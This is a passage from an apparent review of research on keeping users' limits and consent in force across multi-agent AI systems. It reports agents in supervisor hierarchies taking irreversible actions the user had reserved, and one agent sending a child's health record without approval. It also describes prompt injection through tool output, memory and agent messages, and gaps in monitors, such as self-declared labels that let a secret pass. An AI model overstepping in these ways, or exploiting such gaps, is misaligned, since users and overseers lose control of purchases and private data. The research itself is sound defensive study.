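| Labels | `passport`, `dates` | `dates` |
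| Destinations | `ticketing` | `fare-search` |
| Further delegations | 0 | 1 |

The price-check agent's grant can then come from the second column, which doesn't include the passport number.

### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five workflows they built, including email sorting, contract summaries and code review. Attackers could plant instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message between agents. The instructions told agents to send data outside, give a sub-agent extra authority or act after a cancellation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 combinations of workflow, location and instruction, and allowed all 45 harmless counterparts. Every attack broke one of DelegateGuard's rules, so the result mostly confirms that the code enforces them.

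The small models in the study rarely resisted the attacks on their own. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. In a longer test, where agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. All 45 harmless runs finished.

All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. A harder set of 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's authority, had the same result:

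| Protection | Attacks that leaked data, of 26 | Harmless tasks blocked, of 5 | Other unauthorised actions allowed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Data labels without grants | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Scan of outgoing content | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers five actions taken after a cancellation and five in which an agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard did better than a simple list on these ten actions, but the two leaked equally often in the main test.

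Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores content can prevent the remaining leaks. If an agent may post where outsiders can see, such a monitor treats an ordinary comment and one that contains a secret the same way. For example, if the flight agent may put Ana's arrival time on a conference's public attendee page, it could also post her passport number there by declaring that the text contains only dates. This was possible in the harder test because agents declared their own labels.

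The result also depends heavily on the first grant. When the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. The prototype has no expiry times, and its revocation stops new transfers but does not delete old copies, so it covers only part of Ana's consent field.

### Keeping only the answer

An agent often needs to read more than it needs to pass on. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether she has a meeting reminder. To answer yes or no, an agent may read a notification that includes a sender, a time, an office address and a phone number. Ordinary agents tend to carry these details into plans, summaries and memory.

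Their system converts the user's request into a small program that specifies what may survive. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters reads only the request, never the private data, and proposes what information it calls for. Ordinary code then turns the proposal into a graph with three kinds of step:

```
find:     is there a meeting reminder?   -> yes / no
combine:  (not needed for this request)
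release:  the yes / no answer
```

Only "find" steps can use the original data. They can check whether something exists, count items, extract a specific value, or produce a short diagnosis with fixed fields. "Combine" steps work on those results, and "release" steps determine what later agents can see. The software builds the outgoing message from released values alone, so the message can't include a phone number that wasn't released. If the data is ambiguous, the software withholds the answer.

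This would help in the earlier case where the flight agent found a cheaper flight on 8 November but couldn't see Ana's calendar. The orchestrator could read the calendar and reply "free" or "not free" without mentioning her medical appointment.

Chen and colleagues tested 1,200 cases, 400 in each of three agent frameworks. A case counted as a full success if the output contained everything the task needed and nothing the user hadn't authorised.

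| Method | Private data kept out | Task information kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| Presidio, which removes personal details | 26.0% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Fides, which tracks information flow | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Removing the rule that builds output only from released values reduced the first figure to 34.9%, so that rule provides most of the privacy. On 493 cases from PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark for judging agents' actions, 77.3% of Purpose IR's actions were both private and helpful, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method.

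None of the tasks in the main test needed a "combine" step, so they didn't test the graph, and a flat list of permitted fields scored the same. On 300 requests that did need several linked steps, the small model and compiler captured the meaning correctly in 194. That rose to 288 with a 27-billion-parameter model. The formal guarantees apply to the program the system produces, so if the model misinterprets the request, the system will release the wrong data despite them.

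### Labels on summaries and inferences

Much private information is hard for software to recognise because, unlike a passport number, it has no fixed form. Suppose Ana tells the orchestrator that she is recovering from knee surgery, and it asks the hotel agent for a ground-floor room with a walk-in shower. The request contains no medical terms, but the hotel could still guess a good deal about her health. If software labelled Ana's message as health data but didn't label the request that a model wrote from it, a monitor checking for that label would let the request through.

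One solution is to give everything a model writes all the labels of everything it has read, much as Zhang's Agent libOS does with sensitivity. This is safe but soon becomes impractical. Once the flight agent has read the passport number, even a date it writes, such as "9 November", gets the passport label, so the agent can't send it to a fare-search site. Somebody then has to decide which derived values are safe to release, which is called declassification. Purpose IR does this for narrow answers. DelegateGuard's prototype assumes that labels survive every transformation and leaves the rules for removing them to whoever deploys it.

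Databases can be more exact. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, use provenance, a record of which input rows contributed to each row of a result. If a result combines customer row a1 with booking rows b1 and b2, its provenance is:

```
a1 × b1  +  a1 × b2
```

A multiplication sign means the query joined two rows, and a plus sign means it merged several combinations into one result. An administrator can set a rule such as "drop any result based on fewer than three people". The system adds the necessary count to the query instead of storing the whole history. This added almost no overhead on most of the test queries. *Data Flow Control* (2026) extends the idea to rules about how data may change, such as a ban on inflating a cost by more than 20%.

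This works because a query specifies exactly which rows it combines. A language model provides no such record of which sentences in its context led to a particular phrase, and nobody can reliably determine this. Summers and colleagues leave extending the approach to agents and their tools as an open problem.

Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal private data when combined. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes two permitted queries about taxpayers where subtracting one result from the other reveals one person's exact figure. Similarly, an agent might ask for the total travel spending of Ana's team of six, then for the total of the other five. If the totals are $14,200 and $12,750, Ana spent $1,450, although both queries satisfy the three-person rule. Existing defences check one call at a time and don't track what a session has revealed overall. Sub-agents make this tracking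 harder, since two of them could each make one of the queries.

Withdrawal is difficult for similar reasons. If Ana withdraws her consent, the travel platform can delete her message about the surgery, but an agent may have saved "prefers ground-floor rooms" in its memory. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in their survey that meets the obligation to delete or revoke what an agent has written to its memory.

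### How often data leaks between agents

*AgentLeak* (2026) measured leaks in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, using five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When several agents split the work, their final answers leaked private data in 27.2% of cases, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But the total for multi-agent systems rose to 68.9% when the benchmark also counted leaks in shared memory and in messages between agents.

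The comparison with single agents isn't quite like for like, because a total for three channels can't be lower than the figure for one. Disclosing data in an internal message is also less serious than disclosing it to a stranger, at least while every agent belongs to one company. The result still shows that a filter on the final answer would miss much of the exposure. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

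*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested orchestrators under attack and found that planted instructions could extract data even when the database enforced access controls. It warns that even a low success rate is a risk, because at one leak in 500 attempts, a company of 100 people could lose sensitive data within five days. That estimate is consistent with each person making one exposed request a day, or 500 in all, which gives about a 63% chance of at least one leak if the attempts are independent.

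### Online advertising's consent string

Advertising companies have passed consent down a chain of firms since 2018. Many European websites use the Transparency and Consent Framework, run by the trade association IAB Europe. When a visitor answers a cookie banner, software from a consent-management company encodes the answer in a short text called the TC String. The string records a yes or no for each purpose on a fixed list, such as building an advertising profile, and for each registered company.

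If the site then auctions advertising space, it sends the string to an exchange, along with details of the visitor and the page. The exchange forwards all of this to companies that may want to bid. Each company is supposed to read the string and use the data only as it permits. This is close to a sticky policy without the encryption.

The string didn't always match the visitor's choice. In 2020, Matte, Bielova and Santos published a study of 1,426 European sites that used the framework. On 141 of them, the string recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. In more detailed tests of 560 sites, 27 recorded consent after the visitor had refused, and 54% had at least one suspected violation.

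Even an accurate consent string can fail if recipients ignore it. Liu, Iqbal and Saxena tested this by opting out and then watching how advertisers bid. They reported that in many cases companies still appeared to collect, use and share the data.

Belgium's data-protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in 2022. Among other things, it objected that companies received the TC String without any safeguard to show that it was valid. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. In March 2024, the EU court held that the TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe can be a joint controller when its members record users' preferences, even without direct access to the strings, because it influences how they record them. IAB Europe isn't automatically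 responsible for what companies later do with the data.

In May 2025, the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but reached much the same conclusion about the string and upheld the fine. It found IAB Europe jointly responsible for processing users' preferences within the framework, but not for the advertising auctions that follow.

### What carries over to agents

In an advertising auction, the consent string arrives together with the data, so a company that is refused consent has already received the data. Agent platforms can check the terms before sending anything, as DelegateGuard does. This is more practical for a booking than for an auction, because a booking can wait a few milliseconds longer and Ana's passport number needs to reach only one airline.

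Signed consent terms would solve only part of the accuracy problem, because the 27 sites that turned a refusal into consent made the error when they recorded the choice. Websites also have a financial incentive to record consent, because they earn more from visitors who accept. A travel platform might have a similar incentive if it earned commission for sharing Ana's details.

The rulings suggest that a consent record for agents would often be personal data too, since it has to identify Ana or her booking. Whoever runs the scheme may also share responsibility for that data if, like IAB Europe, they set binding rules and can suspend members that break them. A standards body that only publishes a format has a weaker connection to the processing, though neither court ruled on that case.

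Advertising's fixed vocabulary is harder to copy. Every company in the framework uses the same short list of purposes and a central register of recipients, so a few bits can record a choice. Agents, however, invent subtasks as they work and may deal with unregistered companies. A short list would probably be enough for travel booking, with purposes such as search, ticketing, payment and border checks. A general assistant would need far more categories, or broader ones that permit uses Ana didn't have in mind.

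## Do a user's limits survive being passed from agent to agent?

Software can copy a token or a data label exactly from one agent to the next. A limit written in ordinary sentences changes more easily, because each agent restates the task in its own words. Suppose Ana is booking a trip to Oslo and tells the orchestrator to ask her before any non-refundable purchase. The orchestrator asks the flight agent to "prefer flexible fares", and the flight agent buys a non-refundable ticket because it is much cheaper. Ana's instruction was lost even though nobody attacked the system and both agents were working on the trip she requested.

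Authorisation drift is the weakening or loss of a user's limit as agents restate a task to each other. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different problem, in which a single agent oversteps unstated limits because extra access looks useful. In one of its examples, an agent searches a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email.

### Stating a limit and keeping it in force

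Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, describe a broader problem they call constraint drift. A safety limit may still appear in the first prompt and the final report but no longer govern what the agents do. For a limit to stay in force, the acting agent must have it at the moment of action, it must apply to the authority the agent is using, software must be able to compare it with the action's effects, and somebody must be able to reconstruct the decision later. They list five places where a limit can weaken:

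| Where | What could happen on Ana's trip |
|---|---|
| Memory | "Ask before non-refundable purchases" becomes "likes flexible fares" in a saved note |
| Delegated authority | Permission to compare fares becomes permission to book |
| Messages and tool inputs | Her passport number ends up in a message to the price-check agent |
| Records | The log shows a purchase but not who approved it |
| Training | Agents that skip the question complete more bookings, so training that rewards bookings favours skipping it |

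Li, Ma and colleagues therefore argue that repeating a limit in prompts is not enough, and that software should store the important limits as part of the system's state and check them before each critical action.

They tested part of this idea on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of leaks between agents. Filtering only the final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9%, but total exposure stayed at about 69% because the agents had already shared the data in messages and memory. Checking every transfer reduced total exposure to 5.7%. They applied these checks to old recordings, so they couldn't observe how agents would react to a redacted message, and they didn't test delegated permissions. The strictest version of the checks also deleted all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain.

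Some limits, such as "be careful with this data", are hard to turn into formal rules. Li, Ma and colleagues would formalise only the limits that determine whether a critical action may go ahead, and leave the rest to written policy or human review.

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from research on access control. Tallam calls authorisation a "flow property", meaning that it has to hold each time agents delegate work, retrieve data or combine results. A check when the user logs in is not enough. The evidence is three faults in one business AI platform, none of which involved an attacker:

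- A gateway couldn't tie a user's login to one workspace, so it fell back to a login that was valid everywhere.
- The software reported that it had applied a workspace limit when it hadn't.
- An extension could present valid credentials even if somebody had built it from unverified code.

The engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail whenever the software couldn't apply the limit. All three faults were in ordinary software, so a limit can lapse even when no language model restates it. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from one system don't prove the general argument. Neither paper measured how often agents exceed a user's limits when they delegate.

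### How MasDrift works

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a user's limits survive being passed between agents, using a benchmark of 600 invented office tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales, customer support, healthcare and law. In each task, the agents must do some preparation but may not take certain actions until the user approves. In one, they must check pending supplier payments and draft a batch for approval, but they must not issue a payment, notify a supplier or post to the ledger.

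The agents have tools for both the permitted and the reserved actions. An average task offers about 11 tools and reserves three actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible. The tasks include no planted instructions or malicious agents, so the agents' only incentive to take a reserved action is to finish the job.

Xu and colleagues compared nine arrangements:

- One agent works alone with the full request.
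- Two, four or eight peers can hand the task to one another, and any of them may give the final answer. A second version with four peers gives them specialist roles.
- In a hierarchy with one, two or three levels of supervisors, each supervisor directs two agents, and only the agents at the bottom are workers. A second two-level version also has specialist roles, including a worker who checks compliance.

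In five of the six model configurations, every agent uses the same model: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. In the sixth, Sol runs the lead agent and Nano runs every agent below it.

Fixed rules determine whether the agents completed every required step and whether a reserved action took effect. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether sensitive data reached the wrong audience and whether the user's limit was weak or missing in what an acting agent received. It agreed with human labels on 92% of the judgments about disclosure and 91% of those about weak or missing limits.

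### Peers and hierarchies

These are averages over the five single-model configurations, without any added defence:

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% | 6 |
| Two peers | 0.8% | 87.0% | 10 |
| Four peers | 0.8% | 86.3% | 10 |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 85.7% | 10 |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% | 15 |
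| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% | 33 |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% | 69 |

Going from one level of supervisors to three raised completion by 4.6 percentage points, but it also raised the share of tasks with unauthorised actions from 2.7% to 19.8%. The third level accounted for only half a point of the gain in completion but eight points of the rise in unauthorised actions. Adding peers made almost no difference, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the increase. Specialist roles didn't help hierarchies, and the two-level version with a compliance worker took unauthorised actions in 12.6% of tasks.

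Hierarchies weren't worse on every measure. With DeepSeek, peer networks exposed sensitive data to the wrong audience in 9.5% to 18% of tasks, and hierarchies did so in 8% to 12.7%.

Agents in deeper hierarchies also made many more tool calls, so they had more chances to make an unauthorised one. The published averages imply about five unauthorised calls per thousand with one level and about 11 with three, compared with about one among eight peers. The rate therefore rose with depth, but by much less than the share of affected tasks did.

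The instructions differed too. Xu and colleagues told workers in hierarchies to complete their assignment "end-to-end" and use all the relevant tools it implied, and told supervisors to consider using any remaining tools before finishing. Peers received neither instruction. This difference could have raised both completion and unauthorised actions in hierarchies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having supervisors.

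The low rate for single agents applies to limits the user has stated. Cao and colleagues tested single agents on 648 tasks where the limits instead followed from professional norms and the software's policies, and where an unauthorised shortcut looked useful. The most capable models took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. The tasks were designed as a stress test, so these figures don't indicate how often agents take such shortcuts in normal use.

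### Where the limit disappears

In one MasDrift task, a school asks for a fictional child's immunisation record. The agents must check the guardian's consent and prepare a packet for a nurse to review before anything goes to the school. The lead agent passes this limit correctly to both team supervisors. One supervisor sends its two workers empty messages, and both workers infer the goal and send the record. The other supervisor, which still has the limit, stops at the draft. The lead finally reports that nothing has been sent to the school.

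The supervisors' instructions already required every handoff to include a heading for the "user authorization boundary". The test software used whatever the supervisor had just written as the handoff message, so the message was empty if the supervisor had written nothing. Two of the three published examples involve empty messages. Software could prevent this type of loss by attaching the user's stated limits to every handoff.

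Xu and colleagues report that 88% of the losses they could locate happened at the first handoff, where the first agent restates the request. With three levels of supervisors, the figure was still 72%. But three-quarters of these losses come from the two configurations that Sol led. With DeepSeek, only 53% happened at the first handoff. Some of the counts also conflict with other results in the paper. For Qwen, the breakdown contains 733 losses, while the reported loss rates imply about 55. The finding is therefore best supported when Sol leads.

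Lost limits don't explain most of the unauthorised actions in MasDrift. With Qwen and three levels of supervisors, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only 1.3%. In at least 32% of tasks, then, an agent overstepped without the judge finding a lost limit. The judge missed about one loss in six compared with human labels, which is far too few to explain this gap. Many agents may have received the limit and ignored it, or decided that they no longer needed the user's approval. MasDrift provides good evidence that agents in these hierarchies overstep, but weaker evidence that handoffs are the cause.

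### A strong lead with weaker workers

Running a strong model as the lead and cheaper models as workers saves money, and Anthropic's research system had a similar arrangement. In MasDrift's hierarchies, this combination did worse than either model alone:

| Average over hierarchies | All Sol | Sol leading Nano | All Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | 1.0% | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| Limit lost in a handoff | 46.5% | 50.9% | 1.7% |
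| Tasks completed | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

When Sol led, it failed to pass on the limit in about half of the runs, whereas Nano usually passed it on. When Sol left the limit out, Sol workers rarely did anything unauthorised, but Nano workers often did. Testing Sol alone would therefore understate how often a team with a Sol leader and Nano workers does something unauthorised.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to coordination rather than model strength. Their figures don't fully support this, since the all-Sol and mixed teams had the same structure but very different results. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) studied a different failure, in which an orchestrator accepts false claims from a sub-agent's summary. Errors increased as the sub-agent got weaker relative to its orchestrator, and delegation added no errors when both were the same strong model.

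The all-Sol figures also seem to come from fewer tasks. The paper reports 600 tasks for every configuration, but its token totals and count of lost limits both fit 200 for all-Sol. If so, about eight tasks had unauthorised actions in 800 runs. The gap between 1.0% and 24.9% is too large to be chance, though the smaller set may have been easier.

### Two ways to check each call

Xu and colleagues then tested two defences. In both, a separate model first reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a policy with one rule for each tool. Each rule has a scope, such as "flights from Madrid to Oslo", and a stage, which determines whether the agent may use the tool now, after approval or never. Software then checks every call like this:

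```
            0                  1                    2
scope       call fits rule     unclear              outside rule
stage       allowed now        needs approval       never
verdict     allow              ask the user         refuse

verdict = the higher of the scope and stage numbers

Source:  every call uses the original policy, P0
Chain:   P0 -> P1 -> P2 ...  each is no wider than the last,
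         and a call uses the policy that reached the agent
```

If the flight agent tries to buy a non-refundable ticket to Oslo, the software asks Ana, because the call is within scope (0) but needs approval (1). If the agent tries to buy a ticket to Rome, the software refuses whatever the stage, because the scope number is 2.

The defences differ only in which policy applies. With Source, the original policy stays outside the group of agents, and the software looks it up for every call. With Chain, each handoff carries a policy that can be narrower than the sender's but never wider. The results cover all eight multi-agent arrangements:

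| Models | Unauthorised: no defence | Source | Chain | Completed: no defence | Source | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
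| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 89.7% | 57.9% |

Chain almost eliminated unauthorised actions but stopped a lot of legitimate work. It blocked between 7.1% and 54.5% of the required calls that agents attempted, and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Source blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and lowered completion by an average of 1.6 points. Source increased model token use by 6.6% to 19.3%, compared with 16.2% to 42.0% for Chain.

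Source had caught most of the unauthorised actions that remained under it. The test had no real user, so a stand-in said yes whenever the software asked for approval. Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused every time. Unauthorised actions fell to between 0% and 0.1%, and completion fell by up to another 1.1 points, or 5.8 for Sol. Results with a real user would probably fall somewhere in between, though the recalculation couldn't show whether agents would find another way to finish after a refusal.

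Besides checking tool calls, the defences added text about the policy to the agents' prompts. With Source, the share of all-Sol runs in which a handoff lost the limit fell from 44.7% to 1.1%. The added text probably contributed to this drop, since refusing a tool call can't change an earlier message. Chain's figures are near-perfect mostly because agents rarely attempted reserved actions, with at most six attempts in each configuration.

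### Why the carried policy blocked so much

Chain's additional blocking must have come from agents narrowing the original policy, P0, as they passed it on. If every agent had passed on P0 unchanged, Chain would have applied the same policy as Source to every call. This is a narrower conclusion than Xu and colleagues', which is that looking up the original policy is more reliable than carrying one down the chain.

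The paper's main text attributes the excessive narrowing to the delegating agents, but its appendix says a separate model proposed the changes. That model received the sender's policy, the subtask, the recipient's role and the tools, but not the user's original request. Ordinary code prevented it from widening a rule, but nothing stopped it from narrowing one too far. If the orchestrator's message to the flight agent says only "look into flights to Oslo", the model could reasonably remove the booking tool. No agent further down that branch could then restore it.

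So the result is evidence against letting this kind of model narrow a policy at every handoff, but not against signed delegation chains, which can carry limits that a developer has set. Xu and colleagues also didn't test the approach favoured by *Bounded Agents* (2026), in which infrastructure computes and enforces the reduction at each handoff. Training might help, as it did in *From Procedures to Permissions*, where models learned to grant narrower permissions and completed more tasks. But the result is a reason for caution about token designs that let a model choose the scope, because a token enforces a scope that is too narrow just as strictly as a good one.

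Source also depends on a model, and if that model misunderstands the request when it writes the original policy, the mistake applies to every call. In MasDrift, Source's decisions on required and reserved actions were 97.7% to 99.2% accurate, but each request stated clearly what needed approval, whereas Ana might only say "nothing too expensive".

The tasks are also all synthetic and in English, and none involves coding, browsing the open web or a user who changes their mind partway through. Xu and colleagues ran each combination once, and they acknowledge that depth varied with the number of handoffs and tool calls. They cite the July 2026 Codex deletions as an example of the same failure, although OpenAI attributed those to a mistaken command.

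### When to look up a limit and when to carry it

A central record is useful when limits change. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a system that represents users, agents and resources as a network of relationships and decides each request from the network's current state. If Ana lowers her flight limit from $900 to $700 during the search, the next check can use the new figure without relying on the agents to remember it or pass it on correctly.

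Checking at every step has costs, though. Tallam compares three times at which software can check authorisation:

| Time of check | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | Simple | The agent may use access that the user has since withdrawn |
| Each access | Reflects the current limits | The task may stop halfway |
| Before results go to the user | Keeps unauthorised results from the user | The work may be wasted |

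The last of these would also be too late for a purchase.

Agents also have to be able to reach and trust the central record. MasDrift ran everything on one system, but an outside hotel agent might not have access to the travel platform's policy. Even with access, the hotel company would need to trust that policy, and live checks would raise the same privacy and reliability problems as asking an issuer about every token. A signed record that travels with the task lets the hotel company check the limits itself.

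However, a carried record goes out of date. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers the case where a sub-agent's credential is still valid but something has gone wrong with an agent above it. For example, an attacker might take over the orchestrator while the flight agent's token still has an hour left. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking everything below the orchestrator can cut off agents that others are sharing, and may still not stop a message or reservation that has already left the system. If the flight and hotel agents share a currency converter, cancelling the flight could leave the hotel agent without the converter.

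Short expiry times limit damage less when agents are fast. Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that the number of unauthorised actions after a revocation can grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute could make 100 unauthorised calls if its permission were revoked five minutes before its token expired. If it had to renew its permission after every ten calls, it could make at most ten, however fast it worked.

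### Carrying a limit and checking that it is current

Several designs combine the two approaches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at each handoff and checking it again before every privileged action, especially after a delay or a retry. A request from another agent doesn't count as proof of authorisation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which an agent's credentials work only while it keeps receiving proof that its parent is still active. If the parent stops, its sub-agents lose authority after a short, known delay.

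Li, Ma and colleagues give the most detailed version. Each agent carries a permission that covers its task, scope, budget and expiry, together with a signed fingerprint of the system's current limits. Before a critical action, software checks that:

1. the fingerprint matches the current limits;
2. the permission is valid and nobody has revoked it;
3. the action's effects are within the permission's scope;
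4. the data may go where the agent wants to send it;
5. the action satisfies every other active rule, and the agent has supplied the required evidence.

If Ana lowers her limit to $700, the flight agent's old fingerprint no longer matches, and the software blocks the purchase until the agent has the new limits.

This could be awkward with many agents, because the fingerprint also covers the remaining budget and the audit log, so it changes after every critical action. On a strict reading, a hotel booking would invalidate the flight agent's fingerprint even though Ana's rules hadn't changed, and agents working at the same time would have to keep getting new ones. A separate version number for the rules would avoid this, but the software would still have to check the remaining budget before each purchase. Li, Ma and colleagues call the design a blueprint. Their replay of AgentLeak tested only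 the checks on data transfers and the audit log.

For Ana's trip, the travel platform could attach a signed, unchanged copy of her original limits to every handoff and let developers set a narrower scope for each type of sub-agent. An outside hotel agent could search using only that copy and contact the platform only before it paid or sent personal data. If it couldn't reach the platform, it would lose the booking but stay within Ana's limits. MasDrift didn't include a design like this, so how much it would reduce task completion is unknown.

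## What do checks outside the model stop, and what do they miss?

Limits attached to each handoff protect Ana only if some program can stop a purchase regardless of what the agents' models output. Such a program is called a reference monitor, and MasDrift's two defences and DelegateGuard are examples. A reference monitor can enforce written rules that software can check, but it can't supply a missing rule or judge whether a permitted purchase is sensible.

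### A reference monitor at work

The monitor usually runs in a gateway between the agents and their tools, and the agents have no other route to the airline. Suppose the flight agent's model outputs a call to book an $850 refundable fare:

1. The gateway holds the call and identifies the agent from its credential, ignoring anything the model wrote about who it is.
2. It looks up the session's record, which includes what each agent may do, what the agents have already done and spent, and which approvals Ana has given or withdrawn.
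3. It compares the call with the record.
4. It logs its decision, then forwards the call or returns a refusal.

If the gateway can't find Ana's approval or reach its log, it should fail closed, meaning it refuses the call. If the gateway let calls through in these cases, attackers would have a reason to break it. But failing closed also means that a fault in the log can stop every booking on the platform.

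A gateway can check only what passes through it. When an agent asks to run a script, that may be just the script's name. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore checks system calls, so it can block one harmful step inside a tool while the rest continues. At that level, though, a purchase appears only as a network connection, and the fare conditions may not be visible. AgentBouncer also uses a language model to judge whether a request is necessary and safe, so a check outside the agent can still depend on a model. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor around the agent's whole environment and checks only what crosses the boundary, ignoring temporary files inside it.

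### The Agentic Principal Chain

*Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, describes one monitor in detail. Its Agentic Principal Chain is a session record that covers the user, the orchestrator and every sub-agent. The record contains the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, the budget, the declared task, and a history of the agents' actions. The gateway creates and signs the record when the session starts and narrows it at each handoff, and the model can't edit any of it.

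The gateway allows an action only if it passes six checks:

| Check | What must hold | When the flight agent books |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The caller is a verified member of the chain | The credential belongs to the flight agent |
| Scope | The action is within scope, completes no forbidden combination and exceeds no budget ceiling | It may book with this airline |
| Context | The request belongs to this task and policy version | Nobody copied it from another trip |
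| Approval | A high-impact action has a single-use approval for these exact details | Ana approved this fare and not a dearer one |
| Evidence | The gateway can record the action first | The log is available |
| Intent | The action fits the declared task | The task includes booking a flight |

The fourth check starts with a score:

```
impact = w1 × irreversibility + w2 × blast radius + w3 × data sensitivity
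```

Each factor ranges from 0 to 1, and blast radius means how much damage the action could do. The operator sets the weights and the threshold above which the gateway requires approval.

In strict mode, the sixth check refuses actions outside the declared task, while its two milder modes allow and flag them. If the operator hasn't declared a task, the gateway skips this check, so the omission doesn't block the action, although the design otherwise fails closed.

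The budget has six ceilings: the number of handoffs, total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. A sub-agent's ceilings can't exceed its parent's. None of them limits dollars spent on tickets, so Ana's $1,500 would still need a ledger that enforces budget conservation.

### Forbidden combinations

The most distinctive part of the design is a list of actions that are acceptable separately but not together. For example, an agent that may read confidential files and send external messages could leak a file, so the list can forbid that pair. Once any agent in the session has read a confidential file, the gateway blocks external messages from every agent in the session. Longer rules cover three or more actions in a particular order. Sub-agents inherit every rule and can't remove any.

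The gateway compares types of action and doesn't track the data. After the orchestrator has read Ana's confidential profile, a message asking the hotel about breakfast would break the rule, just as one containing her passport number would. To avoid blocking legitimate work, the declared task can switch off a pair if it explicitly needs both actions. Ana's trip needs both, because an agent has to read her passport number and send it to the carrier. The pair rule would then no longer protect the number, and the gateway would have to rely on its other checks, such as the list of permitted recipients.

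*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a method that instead records how sensitive the session has become. The sensitivity level rises when an agent opens a more sensitive document and can't fall until the session ends. An agent that has opened only public files could therefore keep sending messages. But once the level has risen, the method has the same problem with the question about breakfast.

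### Two theorems and their assumptions

*Bounded Agents* proves two results. The first is that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent:

```
reach(agent) = resources in its scope whose damage score
               is at most (its ceiling - what the chain has used)

reach(child) ⊆ reach(parent)
```

The proof assumes that scopes only narrow, that each child starts with its parent's used budget already counted, and that a resource has the same damage score for every agent. The paper's illustrative damage scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. By default, each handoff multiplies the ceiling by 0.7. If an orchestrator has an unused ceiling of 0.9, its sub-agent gets 0.63, which is too low to reach the customer record.

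The theorem allows the child's reach to equal the parent's, so it doesn't guarantee any narrowing. It also compares agents along one chain and doesn't bound the damage that several siblings could do together.

The second theorem is that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It holds if each such outcome requires at least one pair of action types that the list forbids. When an agent proposes the second action in that pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses.

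This proof requires a complete list that stays fixed during the session and a gateway that decides one action at a time. If the gateway checked two sub-agents at once, each could take half of a forbidden pair before the history showed the other half, much as three agents overspent Khan's shared counter. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) also note that the proof depends on adequate rules and one-at-a-time decisions. Nobody has yet checked either proof by machine.

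### What the evaluation found

Muruaga used three public benchmarks of attacks on agents. In InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, software checked prepared cases without running a model. In AgentDojo, the test added the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate an attacker with complete control of the model.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with them |
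|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive (200) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy (200) | 100% | 30.0% |
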